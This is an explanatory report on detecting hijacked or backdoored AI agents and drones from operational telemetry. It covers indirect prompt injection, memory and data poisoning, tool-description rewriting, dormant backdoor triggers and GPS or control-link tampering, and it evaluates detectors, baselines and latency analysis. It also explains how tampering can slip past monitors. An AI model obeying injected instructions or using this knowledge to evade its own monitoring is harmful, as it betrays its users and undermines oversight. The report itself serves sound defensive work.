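# Detecting hijacked or backdoored AI agents from anomalies in their operational telemetry

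## How agents are tampered with and what telemetry can show

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools or a machine such as a drone. Tampering is any unauthorised change to the agent's instructions, inputs, memory, tools, model or control link. An agent under an attacker's influence may work more slowly, do its work worse or leave part of it undone. These effects can appear in telemetry, the measurements and logs that an agent and its surroundings produce in operation. Detecting tampering from telemetry means recording how an agent normally behaves, then looking for departures that an attack explains better than chance, bad weather or a software update does.

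The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the word "agent" has no settled definition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes software agents as running in a loop. A program prompts a model, processes the output, for instance by extracting a function to call and its inputs, and puts the result into the next prompt. An operator can record each pass through the loop as a step.

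A drone is an agent in this sense when an AI model selects its actions. Many drones instead follow a pre-planned route or a human pilot's commands, and much of what engineers know about tampering comes from them. That knowledge largely applies to drones with an AI model on board, which also depend on firmware, a radio and a satellite receiver.

### Where an attacker can get in

Attackers need the least access when they tamper with an agent through the text it reads. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of which parts carry authority. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agent security. Anyone who can add text to a web page, email or document that the agent reads may therefore be able to give it orders without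 access to the computer it runs on. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, as distinct from direct prompt injection, in which the user types the malicious text. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from a stranger with hidden instructions telling an email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. Such attacks often harm the agent's own user.

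A developer places an agent's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, before everything else the model reads. They describe the agent's purpose and how to pursue it, and the model may give them more weight than other input. An attacker who edits them changes every later run.

Memory lets an agent carry notes from one task to the next, including false ones. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on a corrupted premise long after the message that planted it is gone. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that don't require breaking into the memory store, because ordinary-looking queries lead the agent to write the false record itself.

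A compromised tool can run malicious code, and its replies can carry injected instructions straight into the model's context. An attacker can also steer an agent towards the wrong tool by rewriting a tool's description, because agents choose tools by reading their descriptions.

Attackers can also tamper with the model itself. An attacker who controls part of the training data can teach the model a hidden behaviour, which Vassilev and colleagues call data poisoning. One who controls the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can alter them directly. A business that downloads a model from someone else also takes on any tampering already done to it.

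Drones and robots have further weak points, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh et al., 2025) sorts by component. An attacker who rewrites the firmware, the code built into the machine's hardware, can take complete control. An intruder on the control link, the radio connection to the ground station, may alter messages in transit, replay old ones or pose as the legitimate controller. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so a false signal slightly stronger than the real one can mislead a drone about its position. Malware in the ground station can make the operator lose control of every drone flown from it, and a compromised part or update from a supplier may do its damage before the drone reaches its owner.

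### Hijacking and backdoors

Hijacking is tampering that redirects an agent while it is in use. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses "agent hijacking" as another name for indirect prompt injection, with stealing a user's data and running malicious code as example harms. The term applies equally well when an intruder takes over a drone's control link in mid-flight.

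A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in an agent beforehand and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a place, a date or a physical object, such as a sign beside a road. For example, an invoice agent might check every bill correctly except those with one particular reference number, which it approves without reading. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, because a backdoor that activated often would disrupt the agent's ordinary work and make its users suspicious.

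Hijacking and backdoors differ more in timing than in the attacker's entry point. A poisoned memory, for example, can redirect the next task or sit unused until a certain question retrieves it. The difference matters a lot for detection, because an operator who has run an agent for months before a hijacking has clean telemetry to compare against. If the agent arrived with a backdoor, the operator has no such baseline, and the agent can work as well as an untouched one while the backdoor is dormant, so finding it takes other methods.

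### Telemetry and traces

OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introduction to a widely used open standard for monitoring software, divides telemetry into logs, metrics and traces. A log is a timestamped message. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the error rate in the past hour. A trace records one request's path through a system as a set of spans, each describing a single operation with its name, time and other details. An agent's trace records the steps of one run in order.

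Below is an invented trace from an agent that reads an invoice and emails a summary to the accounts department. The operation names come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which are still in development.

| Start | Duration | Operation | Agent or tool | Input tokens | Output tokens | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 5.4 s | invoke_agent | invoice-checker, version 2.3 | – | – | none |
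| 0.0 s | 1.6 s | chat | – | 1,840 | 60 | none |
| 1.6 s | 0.4 s | execute_tool | read_invoice | – | – | none |
| 2.0 s | 2.1 s | chat | – | 3,310 | 140 | none |
| 4.1 s | 0.3 s | execute_tool | send_email | – | – | none |
| 4.4 s | 1.0 s | chat | – | 3,480 | 35 | none |

The top row covers the whole run. Each "chat" row is a call to the model. Tokens are the short chunks of text that models read and write. The input grows from 1,840 tokens to 3,310 after the agent opens the invoice, because the program has added the invoice's text to the next prompt.

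Everything in the table is metadata, which describes an action without including the text or data it carried. The content would be the invoice itself, the wording of the email and the address it went to. In OpenTelemetry's conventions, the system instructions and the messages sent to the model are "opt-in" fields, which are recorded only if the operator turns them on.

This drone record, also invented, covers three seconds of a flight due north. Its fields come from the common message set of MAVLink, a protocol that drones and ground stations use to exchange data, with the units converted to everyday ones.

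| Time since start-up | Latitude | Height above home | Speed north | Pitch | Satellites visible | Battery | Packets dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 312 s | 51.500000° | 40.1 m | 8.0 m/s | −0.09 rad | 14 | 71% | 0.2% |
| 313 s | 51.500072° | 40.0 m | 8.0 m/s | −0.09 rad | 14 | 71% | 0.2% |
| 314 s | 51.500144° | 40.1 m | 8.0 m/s | −0.08 rad | 14 | 71% | 0.3% |

Other MAVLink messages include a heartbeat, which confirms that a component is present and responding, and a ping, which measures delay on the link. The protocol also reports the raw GPS reading separately from the drone's estimate of its position, which may draw on other sensors such as accelerometers.

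The columns of a flight record are related by physics. A drone moving north at 8 metres a second should gain about 0.000072 degrees of latitude every second, and the drone in this record does. No similar law determines how many tokens a software agent should use to process an invoice, so its normal range has to be learned by observing it at work.

### From tampering to an alarm

A correct alarm depends on a chain of four links, any one of which can fail.

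1. The tampering must change what the agent does. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor in a drone's vision model, with a certain painted marker as its trigger, and the drone never flies over that marker. Every flight is normal. The danger is real, but flight telemetry contains no sign of it.

2. The change must alter something that the operator records. Hidden text in an invoice makes the agent above email its summary to a stranger instead of the accounts department. The steps are the same and so are the timings, and the trace has no column for the recipient.

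3. The alteration must exceed normal variation. Say that the invoice agent's runs last 6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation (a usual measure of spread) of 1.5 seconds. An injected instruction to make one extra search adds a second. The run is then two-thirds of a standard deviation above average, and plenty of honest runs are slower.

4. Someone must rule out innocent causes. A drone falls behind schedule and its battery drains faster than usual, so the operator grounds the fleet and calls in investigators. There was a headwind. The same mistake can run the other way, when an operator blames the wind for an intruder's work.

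Some attacks change behaviour in ways that are easy to look for. Vassilev and colleagues describe injected instructions that make a model do a time-consuming task before it answers, forbid it to use a search function or make it summarise its sources wrongly. These could appear in telemetry as delays, missing searches and a fall in quality. Shrestha and colleagues note that malicious code on a drone may keep the processor busy and drain the battery, and MAVLink has fields for processor load and battery level. But an attacker who wants a single file does not need to slow the agent down or spoil its results. A hijacked agent can complete both the attacker's task and the user's, so the user has little reason to report a problem.

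The probabilities of the first three links multiply. If 90% of attacks change behaviour, 80% of those changes touch something recorded, and 70% of the recorded changes stand out from normal variation, then about half of all attacks raise an alarm (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504). In this invented example, a better detector using the same records could raise only the 70%. If testers count only the attacks that changed behaviour, the original detector's measured detection rate is 56% instead of 50%.

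### Measuring how well a detector works

Anomaly detection looks for observations that do not fit the normal pattern. It scores each new run by its distance from a baseline, the record of normal behaviour. One of the simplest scores is the number of standard deviations used above, *z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*, where *x* is the new measurement, *μ* the baseline average and *σ* the baseline standard deviation. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold. This method needs no examples of past attacks, but a high score only means that a run is unusual, and agents do unusual things for many reasons.

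Suppose testers run an agent 100 times and tamper with 10 of the runs, so they know which runs were tampered with. Their detector sorts the runs into three levels of anomaly.

| Anomaly score | Tampered runs | Untampered runs | Detection rate if the alarm sounds at this level or above | False-positive rate at the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 9 | 60% | 10% |
| Medium | 2 | 18 | 80% | 30% |
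| Low | 2 | 63 | 100% | 100% |

The detection rate is the share of tampered runs that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of untampered runs that raise one. With the threshold at "high", the detector catches 6 of the 10 tampered runs and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 others. Lowering the threshold to "medium" catches two more tampered runs but raises the number of false alarms from 9 to 27. At "low", the detector flags every run, so its alarms no longer help to separate tampered runs from untampered ones. Readers can therefore learn very little from a detection rate quoted without its false-positive rate.

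The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes the whole trade-off in one number. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen tampered run above a randomly chosen untampered one, with ties counting as half. The 10 tampered and 90 untampered runs make 900 possible pairs. The tampered run scores higher in 612 of them and ties in 216, so the AUROC is (612 + 108) / 900, or 0.8. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

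AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it does not depend on the alarm threshold, but an operator still has to choose one. At the "high" setting, 9 of this detector's 15 alarms are false. False alarms make up an even larger share where fewer than one run in ten is tampered with.

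## Recording telemetry and learning what is normal

An anomaly detector compares new runs with a baseline, so any mistake in the baseline carries over into its alarms. To build a baseline, the operator chooses which fields to record, puts the collector where the agent cannot alter it, logs every change to the agent, and keeps data for each model version and type of task separate. The operator has to do this before an attack, because past runs cannot be recorded afterward.

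### Choosing the fields

Detecting tampering requires more data than the times, token counts and errors an engineer needs to work out why an agent is slow. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for calls to models and tools, and its agent conventions add fields for the whole run. These are the most useful fields for detecting tampering.

| Field | Recorded by default? | What it can help to reveal |
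|---|---|---|
| Agent version | Yes, if available | Whether a change in behaviour coincides with a release |
| Model requested and model that answered | Yes, if available | A substituted or updated model |
| Input and output tokens | Yes | Extra text in the prompt, or unusually long output |
| Tool name and error type | Yes | Added, missing or failing calls |
| Tool description | Yes, if available | A rewritten description that steers the agent to the wrong tool |
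| Conversation identifier | Yes, if available | Earlier messages that may have planted an instruction |
| System instructions and messages | No | An edited system prompt or injected text |
| Tool arguments and results | No | A wrong recipient, a swapped file or a false reply |

The bottom two rows matter a great deal. For example, the tool's arguments include the address to which a hijacked invoice agent sends its summary.

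Standard fields also leave out anything specific to the agent's job. Google Cloud's *Instrument ADK applications with OpenTelemetry* suggests adding code to record the resources each tool uses, breaches of business rules and quality scores for the agent's answers. For an invoice agent, this code could record whether each total matches the purchase order.

Many monitoring systems keep only a sample of traces to save space, but an operator who keeps one trace in ten will probably have no record of a hijacking that happens once. The names of the recorded fields are also still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Operators should stay on one version of the conventions, because a detector may treat a renamed field as missing.

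### Placing the collector

The program that runs the agent often also executes its tools and writes its telemetry. An attacker who gets code running inside that program can then turn off or forge the telemetry. The operator therefore needs at least one record that the agent's program does not write.

Operators can make that record at a gateway, a separate program that all tool calls and their results pass through. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) used gateway logs to collect each tool's input, its output and the order of the calls. A gateway also works when the operator isn't allowed to see the agent's prompts and reasoning.

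A gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. If one of the agent's tools can run arbitrary code, that code may be able to open a network connection that bypasses the gateway. The operator should block other routes out of the machine and give the agent permission to add log entries but not to edit or delete them. The operator can also compare the gateway's list of tool calls with the agent's own trace. If the gateway shows seven calls and the trace shows six, something is wrong with the agent or the logging, and the operator needs to find out which.

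### Logging every change

Developers often switch an agent's model, reword its prompts or add tools, and each change can shift the telemetry as much as an attack would. Without a dated list of these changes, an investigator cannot tell whether a shift came from an update or an attack.

The operator should log both the model name the program requests and the model name returned with the response, because a provider can put a newer model behind the same general name. In OpenTelemetry's examples, a program requests "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613".

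An operator can record hashes of the system prompt and tool descriptions with each run. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, and changing a single character produces a different one. The operator can then check the hashes against the list of approved releases. A hash that changes when nobody has released anything is much better evidence of tampering than a slow run, and finding it takes no statistics. An operator who hosts the model can also hash its weights.

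Hashes can't detect an instruction hidden in an invoice, because it doesn't change the prompt or tools. They also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the operator first hashed it. Memory is hard to check with hashes because it is supposed to change, but recording which run wrote each note lets an investigator trace a false note to its source.

### Keeping separate baselines

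Suppose an agent checks invoices and contracts in equal numbers. Invoices take 6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Contracts take 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If an injected instruction stretches an invoice run to 12 seconds, that run is four standard deviations above the invoice average. A single baseline for both jobs would have an average of 13 seconds and a standard deviation of about 7.6, so the same run would appear slightly faster than average.

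Model versions need separate baselines for the same reason, since one model may be much faster or wordier than another. But every split leaves fewer runs in each group. With bell-shaped data, a standard deviation estimated from 10 runs is typically off by about a quarter, compared with about 5% for 200 runs. An operator with little traffic may have to merge similar tasks and accept a less precise detector.

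A new version of an agent has no telemetry history. Before release, the operator can run it on a fixed set of test tasks to get a rough baseline, then refine that baseline with data from real traffic.

### How a baseline can absorb tampering

An agent may already be compromised when the operator begins recording. Suppose an attacker has planted an instruction that adds 6 seconds to one invoice run in five. The baseline average rises from 6 seconds to 7.2, and the standard deviation rises from 1.5 to about 2.8. A tampered run of 12 seconds would have been 4 standard deviations above the clean average, but is now only 1.7 above the recorded one. If the instruction affects every run, the average becomes 12 seconds and the same run does not deviate from it at all.

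The median helps when only a minority of the runs are bad, because slow runs then move it much less than they move the average. In the contaminated set of runs, the median is about 6.5 seconds. If most of the data is bad, no statistic helps, and the operator needs an outside comparison, such as a fresh installation from a trusted source running the same tasks with inputs that someone has checked.

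Slow change causes a different problem. Many operators recalculate their baselines regularly because workloads change. If the average invoice run lengthens by half a second each month and the operator rebuilds the baseline every month from the previous month's runs, a typical run is never more than a third of a standard deviation above the baseline. After a year, a typical run takes 12 seconds, twice the original time, and the increase has not triggered an alarm.

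To catch this, the operator can keep the first trusted baseline unchanged and score new runs against both it and the updated one. If the gap between the two scores grows, someone should find the reason before accepting the new behavior as normal. The cause may be tampering, or it may be harmless, such as suppliers sending longer invoices.

### Metadata or content

The hardest choice about recording is whether to keep content. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tests how much content helps detect attacks on agents that connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard.

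Zavrak's main dataset, RAS-Eval, contains 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The sessions cover 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. In 82% of the attacks, the attacker changed both a tool's input and its output, and in the rest only one of the two. Zavrak trained the detectors on 70% of the tasks, used 10% to decide when to stop training and tested on the remaining 20%, with no task in more than one group.

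The metadata detectors received the name of each tool, a number derived from a hash of its arguments, and the length of its reply, but no timings or token counts. The content detectors received sentence embeddings of the arguments and replies. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Zavrak compared metadata and content using GraphSAGE, a neural network that treats a session as a set of linked tool calls. It reached an AUROC of 0.64 on metadata and 0.917 on content. Tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many simple decision trees, did better on content, and one of them, XGBoost, reached 0.975. The much simpler logistic regression matched GraphSAGE's 0.917. The detector's input evidently mattered more than its complexity.

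Metadata may still be useful for detecting some attacks. Most of the attacks in RAS-Eval swap one value for another without changing which tools the agent calls, so tool names contain little sign of them. The argument hash can't help much either, because two nearly identical file paths get unrelated hashes. An attack that added an extra call or slowed the agent down would leave more evidence in the metadata, but Zavrak didn't test whether timing would help.

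The content detectors also had weaknesses. GraphSAGE caught 86.9% of attacks that changed both a tool's input and output, but only 36.8% of those that changed the input alone. The lower figure is imprecise because it comes from 57 sessions in a single training run. Still, Zavrak explains convincingly that replacing one file path or document number with another barely changes the embedding. An attacker can send a summary to the wrong address with the same kind of substitution.

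Results were also much worse on a second dataset, ATBench, which has 502 normal and 497 attacked sessions. The sessions typically contain only two or three tool calls each, and together they involve more than 2,000 different tools.

| Dataset | Detector, using content | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | GraphSAGE | 0.917 | 77% | 11% |
| RAS-Eval | XGBoost | 0.975 | 93% | 7% |
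| ATBench | GraphSAGE | 0.762 | 64% | 26% |
| ATBench | Random forest (a tree ensemble) | 0.784 | 61% | 21% |

If an agent behaved like those in ATBench, its operator would get false alarms on at least one in five normal sessions and still miss more than a third of attacks.

### Testing a detector on unfamiliar tasks

Zavrak also found that splitting sessions at random into training and test data, as researchers often do, makes a weak detector look good. On RAS-Eval, a random split puts sessions from the same task in both sets. With a graph network called GAT, the AUROC on metadata was 0.898 under a random split and 0.64 when no task appeared in both sets, a difference of 25.8 percentage points. On content, the difference was 10.1 points.

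The detector had learned to recognise tasks. If nearly all the training sessions that use a certain pair of calendar tools happen to be attacked ones, a detector can learn to flag that pair. It will score well on a random test set, where the same task turns up in the same proportions, but it will fail on a new task. Metadata makes this shortcut easy to learn because tool names readily identify the task.

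Keeping tasks apart doesn't remove every shortcut. The normal sessions in RAS-Eval come from eight language models, while all the attacks target one, glm-4-flash. A content detector might partly be recognising that model's writing style. Zavrak found that metadata couldn't identify the model, but didn't check whether content could. The 0.917 and 0.975 may therefore be somewhat too high.

A fair test of a detector would use the same agent and model for normal and attacked runs, and tasks the detector has never seen. It should also leave at least one kind of attack out of the training data, because real attackers won't limit themselves to the examples in it. Training on earlier runs and testing on later ones shows whether the baseline becomes outdated. The operator should also measure the false-positive rate on the agent's everyday traffic, which may differ greatly from a research dataset.

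### Learning the expected order of actions

Zavrak's detectors learn from labelled attacks, and few operators have thousands of them. When one detector, GAT, was trained with a tenth of the labels, its AUROC on RAS-Eval fell from 0.944 to 0.8, and training it first on normal sessions did not make up the difference. TraceAegis instead learns the expected sequence of tool calls from normal traces alone.

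Liu, Ruan and colleagues give the example of an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The agent looks up symptom keywords, asks for a recommendation and then fetches a checklist from each recommended department. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact them in either order. TraceAegis compares many normal traces to work out which tools must come before others and which can be called in any order. It then cuts each trace into short units, such as the keyword lookup followed by the recommendation and the orthopaedics checklist.

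A language model next summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one trace and arm pain did in another, the rule for orthopaedics covers both. TraceAegis first checks the order of a new trace. If the order is familiar, a language model checks whether the conditions fit, so sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would raise an alarm.

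The researchers tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and on one that handles purchase requests. For each agent, they made 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar order of calls, and half had a familiar order but the wrong conditions. They measured success with F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct; a perfect score is 1. F1 ranged from 0.74 to 0.97, depending on the agent and the language model behind TraceAegis. The language model greatly affected the rate of false alarms. On the hospital agent, the published figures work out to a false-positive rate of about 3% with DeepSeek-V3 and 36% with the much smaller Gemma-3-27B.

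The kind of abnormal trace that TraceAegis caught more often depended on the agent. On the purchasing agent, it caught all 150 traces with steps in an unfamiliar order with every language model, but at most 130 of the 150 traces with wrong conditions. On the hospital agent, it did slightly better on wrong conditions than on unfamiliar order with four of the five language models.

A red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's working agent, which looks for security flaws in software. In one attack, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it finished verifying its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 abnormal sequences the team created. Liu, Ruan and colleagues give no false-positive rate for this trial, so it is hard to say how much work the alarms would have made for the company.

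All three agents follow fairly fixed workflows, which suits the method. A general-purpose assistant would keep calling tools in new, legitimate orders, and TraceAegis would flag them. The method also depends heavily on clean training data. By design, new traces can add to the relationships between tools that it has learned but can never remove them. If one hijacked run gets into the training data, TraceAegis may keep accepting that run's order of calls until someone rebuilds the baseline.

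*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model on bad runs as well as good ones. The researchers started with successful runs from 13 kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and web browsing. They inserted a mistake at a chosen step and had a language model continue the run from there. Some of the altered runs fail, some get stuck in loops, and some continue after the job is finished or has become impossible. Because the researchers chose the step, they knew where each error began without labelling it by hand. They used the resulting 63,484 runs, half of them normal, to train and test the small model.

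TrajAD takes in the task and the agent's reasoning, actions and replies, then classifies the run as normal or abnormal and, if it is abnormal, locates the first faulty step. Its F1, averaged over normal and abnormal runs, was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the training. It identified the faulty step correctly 53.8% of the time, while no untrained model reached 10%. The main test used new runs of tasks seen in training. When the researchers excluded all tasks set in simulated physical environments from training and tested on them, F1 was 83.1%, but the score for finding the faulty step fell to 38.3%.

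None of the errors TrajAD was trained on came from an attacker. If a hijacked agent strays from its task in a similar way, TrajAD could well detect it. But an agent that completes both the user's task and the attacker's may show none of the kinds of mistakes in the training data. TrajAD is better evidence that a model can find where a run went wrong than that it can detect tampering, though finding where a run went wrong would still help an investigator.

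### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

In September 2026, Google was offering a commercial detector called Agent Anomaly Detection in private preview (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*). According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it reads an agent's OpenTelemetry logs and traces. The operator must record the text of prompts and responses, not just metadata, and the agent must use Google's development kit and run on Google's own hosting service.

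The service works in three layers. The first uses statistical tests and small machine-learning models to pick out unusual sessions. The second analyzes the flagged sessions and produces a verdict with a plain-language explanation. The third examines individual tool calls and the history of their parameters. The service runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't delay the agent's work, but a harmful action may be over before the alarm arrives.

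Pogorelec gives the example of an inventory agent whose user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. Each call is legitimate and none fails, but the pattern is unusual. It could be theft or a stocktake, and the second layer is meant to distinguish the two.

Layering saves money because running a language model over every session is expensive, but the cheap first layer limits how much the whole system can detect. If that layer passes on 70% of tampered sessions, the later layers can catch at most 70%. Google's overview gives no detection or false-positive rates, so an operator would have to measure both.

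### The privacy cost of storing content

The content an invoice agent handles includes names, addresses, bank details and prices. Logging it to detect data theft gives the operator a second copy that staff can misuse and intruders can steal.

OpenTelemetry makes content opt-in because it is sensitive and often large, and may fall under privacy law. For live systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing content separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. Engineers can then look for slow runs without being able to read customers' messages. Google's development kit also has a setting that keeps personal information out of the trace. Agent Anomaly Detection currently works only with logs stored in the United States, which may rule it out for some organisations elsewhere.

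A monitoring service can also inspect content and then discard it. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a different Google service that analyses data in memory and keeps it only when it finds an incident. This reduces the privacy risk considerably, but if the service misses an attack, investigators have no content to review later.

Operators can also store the result of a specific check instead of the text. The gateway might check whether an email's recipient is on the list of approved addresses and record only "yes" or "no". This would catch the misdirected invoice summary without storing the address or the message. It works only for dangers that someone anticipated. For everything else, an operator who cannot store content has to rely on metadata.

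## Reading changes in latency

Latency is the time an operation takes from request to result. Almost every monitoring system records it, and an operator can watch it without storing anything the agent reads or writes. Tampering can make a run take longer, but so can a busy server or a long document.

### How tampering changes timing

An injected instruction often gives the agent extra work. Searching a mailbox and forwarding the results, for example, takes at least two more tool calls, and the agent usually calls the model again before each one. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) measured agents on seven sets of test tasks and found that latency rose with the number of passes through the agent's loop.

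An extra input token adds less latency than an extra output token, because a model processes many input tokens at once but writes its output one token at a time. Suppose a model reads 5,000 tokens a second and writes 100. An injected instruction of 500 tokens adds a tenth of a second, while 100 extra tokens of output add one second.

An attacker who reroutes the agent's traffic through another server lengthens the data's path. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a detour of 4,000 kilometres adds at least 20 milliseconds in each direction. A server in the same city would add almost no delay. If the attacker also substitutes a different model, the rate at which tokens arrive will probably change too.

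A relayed control link causes the same kind of delay. Amazon detected such a link after sending a laptop to a systems administrator who was supposedly working in Arizona. Keystrokes took 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers instead of a few dozen, and security software on the laptop raised an alarm, according to heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*. Underhill (2025) reports in *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues* that the user was a North Korean IT worker on the other side of the world. Although this case involved a person at a keyboard, a drone operator could similarly look for a relay by timing ping messages on the control link. A relay close to the drone would be much harder to find because it would add little distance.

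Compromised tools and software libraries use extra processor time because they run the attacker's code as well as their own. But a backdoor in a model's weights doesn't change the time per token if the attacker leaves the model's design unchanged, because the multiplications and additions take the same time whatever the values of the weights. While the backdoor is dormant, the agent also writes the same answers and calls the same tools, so the backdoor can't be detected from latency.

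Once the trigger appears, a backdoored agent may run faster or slower because it is doing something different. An invoice agent backdoored to approve bills without reading them would finish early, so operators should investigate unusually fast runs as well as slow ones.

### Splitting a run into its parts

Total latency includes several delays. A request may wait in a queue at the model server, which then processes the prompt (prefill) and generates the answer token by token (decoding). Tool calls and network transfers also take time, and the agent's own program adds a little between steps.

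An operator who hosts the model can measure the server's share of latency directly. According to vLLM's *Metrics* documentation, this open-source model server records when a request joins the queue, when processing starts and when new tokens appear. Queueing time is the gap between the first two events. Prefill lasts from the start of processing to the first token, and decoding lasts from the first token to the last.

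An operator who rents a model from a provider usually can't see when a request left the queue. The closest substitute is time to first token, which combines network delay, queueing and prefill. OpenTelemetry's *gen ai* fields include a version of this measurement for streamed responses.

Comparing timestamps from different machines can show delays that never happened, because their clocks may disagree. vLLM therefore calculates each interval from two readings of one clock within one program. An operator can still estimate network time by subtracting the server's processing time from the agent's waiting time. If the agent waits 2.3 seconds for an answer and the server takes 2.1 seconds to produce it, the network accounts for about 0.2 seconds.

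The next step is to correct for how much work the run involved. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) gives two simple formulas that serve the purpose:

- model time = time to first token + (output tokens ÷ tokens generated per second)
- tool time = number of calls × time per call, added up over all the tools

Suppose an invoice agent's model normally takes 0.6 seconds to produce its first token and then writes 100 tokens a second, and each tool call takes 0.5 seconds. A typical run has three model calls, 300 output tokens in total and two tool calls, so its expected time is 1.8 + 3.0 + 1.0 = 5.8 seconds. One day, two runs take 9.8 seconds each. The first has 700 output tokens, and the additional 400 account for the extra 4 seconds. The second has the usual 300, so its extra 4 seconds are unexplained.

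The operator needs to investigate the queue, the network and the tools for the second run. The first run could still have been hijacked, even though the formulas account for its length, because an injected instruction may have made the agent write the 400 extra tokens. Correcting latency for tokens and tool calls removes the delay caused by extra work, so the operator also has to check the token and tool-call counts for anomalies.

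### Innocent causes of delay

The same request to the same model can take very different amounts of time. Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, sent identical questions to commercial model services every hour for five days. Llama-3.1-405B took between 6.5 and 449.9 seconds to respond. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the average) was 3.7% for Gemini-1.5-Pro, 36.8% for GPT-4o and 135% for Llama-3.1-70B.

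Location and price also mattered. The coefficient for Llama-3.1-70B was 135% for requests from Wisconsin but 43% for requests from South Carolina. In a separate test, paying OpenAI for priority service cut GPT-4o's average response time from 9.4 seconds to 5.1 and its coefficient from 26% to 16%. These models are old now, but requests to newer ones still queue. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when 32 agent sessions ran at once on a server with a single graphics processor, one request in twenty waited about 8 seconds or longer.

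Tool latency can vary even more than model latency. In Park and colleagues' tests of three open-source agents, tools accounted for 13% to 48% of total latency, and the slowest tool calls took orders of magnitude longer than the fastest. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that tools' share of a task's active time ranged from 0% to 86%. Much of that time went to running software tests, which can be quick or very slow depending on the code.

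| Innocent cause | Part of the run it lengthens | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The provider is busy | Queueing and decoding | Whether other agents using the same model have slowed down |
| Requests go to another region or a cheaper service tier | Network and queueing | Account settings and the server's address |
| The provider has updated the model | Prefill and decoding | The model name returned with the response |
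| Documents or answers are longer | Prefill and decoding | Token counts |
| The server has discarded its saved work on a familiar prompt | Prefill | The cache hit rate, if the operator hosts the model |
| A website or database is slow | Tool time | The same tool's speed in other agents |
| The tool has a bigger job to do | Tool time | The size of its input and output |
| The agent's container is starting from scratch | The time before the first step | Start-up logs |
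| A call failed and the agent tried again | Model or tool time | Error records |

Start-up time is worth measuring separately. In *AgentCgroup*, preparing the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of total task time, so an operator who includes start-up in the latency measurement could mistake a slow start-up for a slow agent.

To rule out a busy provider, the operator can use the method of Bian and colleagues and send the model the same harmless request every hour. If that request slows down along with the agent, the cause is probably the provider or the network. If only the agent slows down, the operator can concentrate on its tools, instructions and inputs.

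### How many runs it takes to detect a delay

Averaging many runs can reveal a delay that no single run shows. Suppose an agent's runs last 8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and tampering adds half a second to every run. The number of runs needed to detect the change is

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *σ* / *δ*)²

where *σ* is the standard deviation and *δ* the added delay. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5% for a test that looks for changes in both directions. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real delay of this size, which statisticians call its power. The answer is (2.8 × 4 / 0.5)², or about 500 runs. Averages of 500 runs have a standard deviation of only 0.18 seconds, and half a second is 2.8 times that.

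An agent that handles 20 invoices a day would need 25 days to produce those 500 runs, and an attacker may need only one run to steal data. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the operator knows the true baseline average and that the runs are independent. If the operator has to estimate the average from an equally large set of earlier runs, each set needs about 1,000 runs. The runs may also not be independent, since heavy load at the provider can slow hundreds of them in a row.

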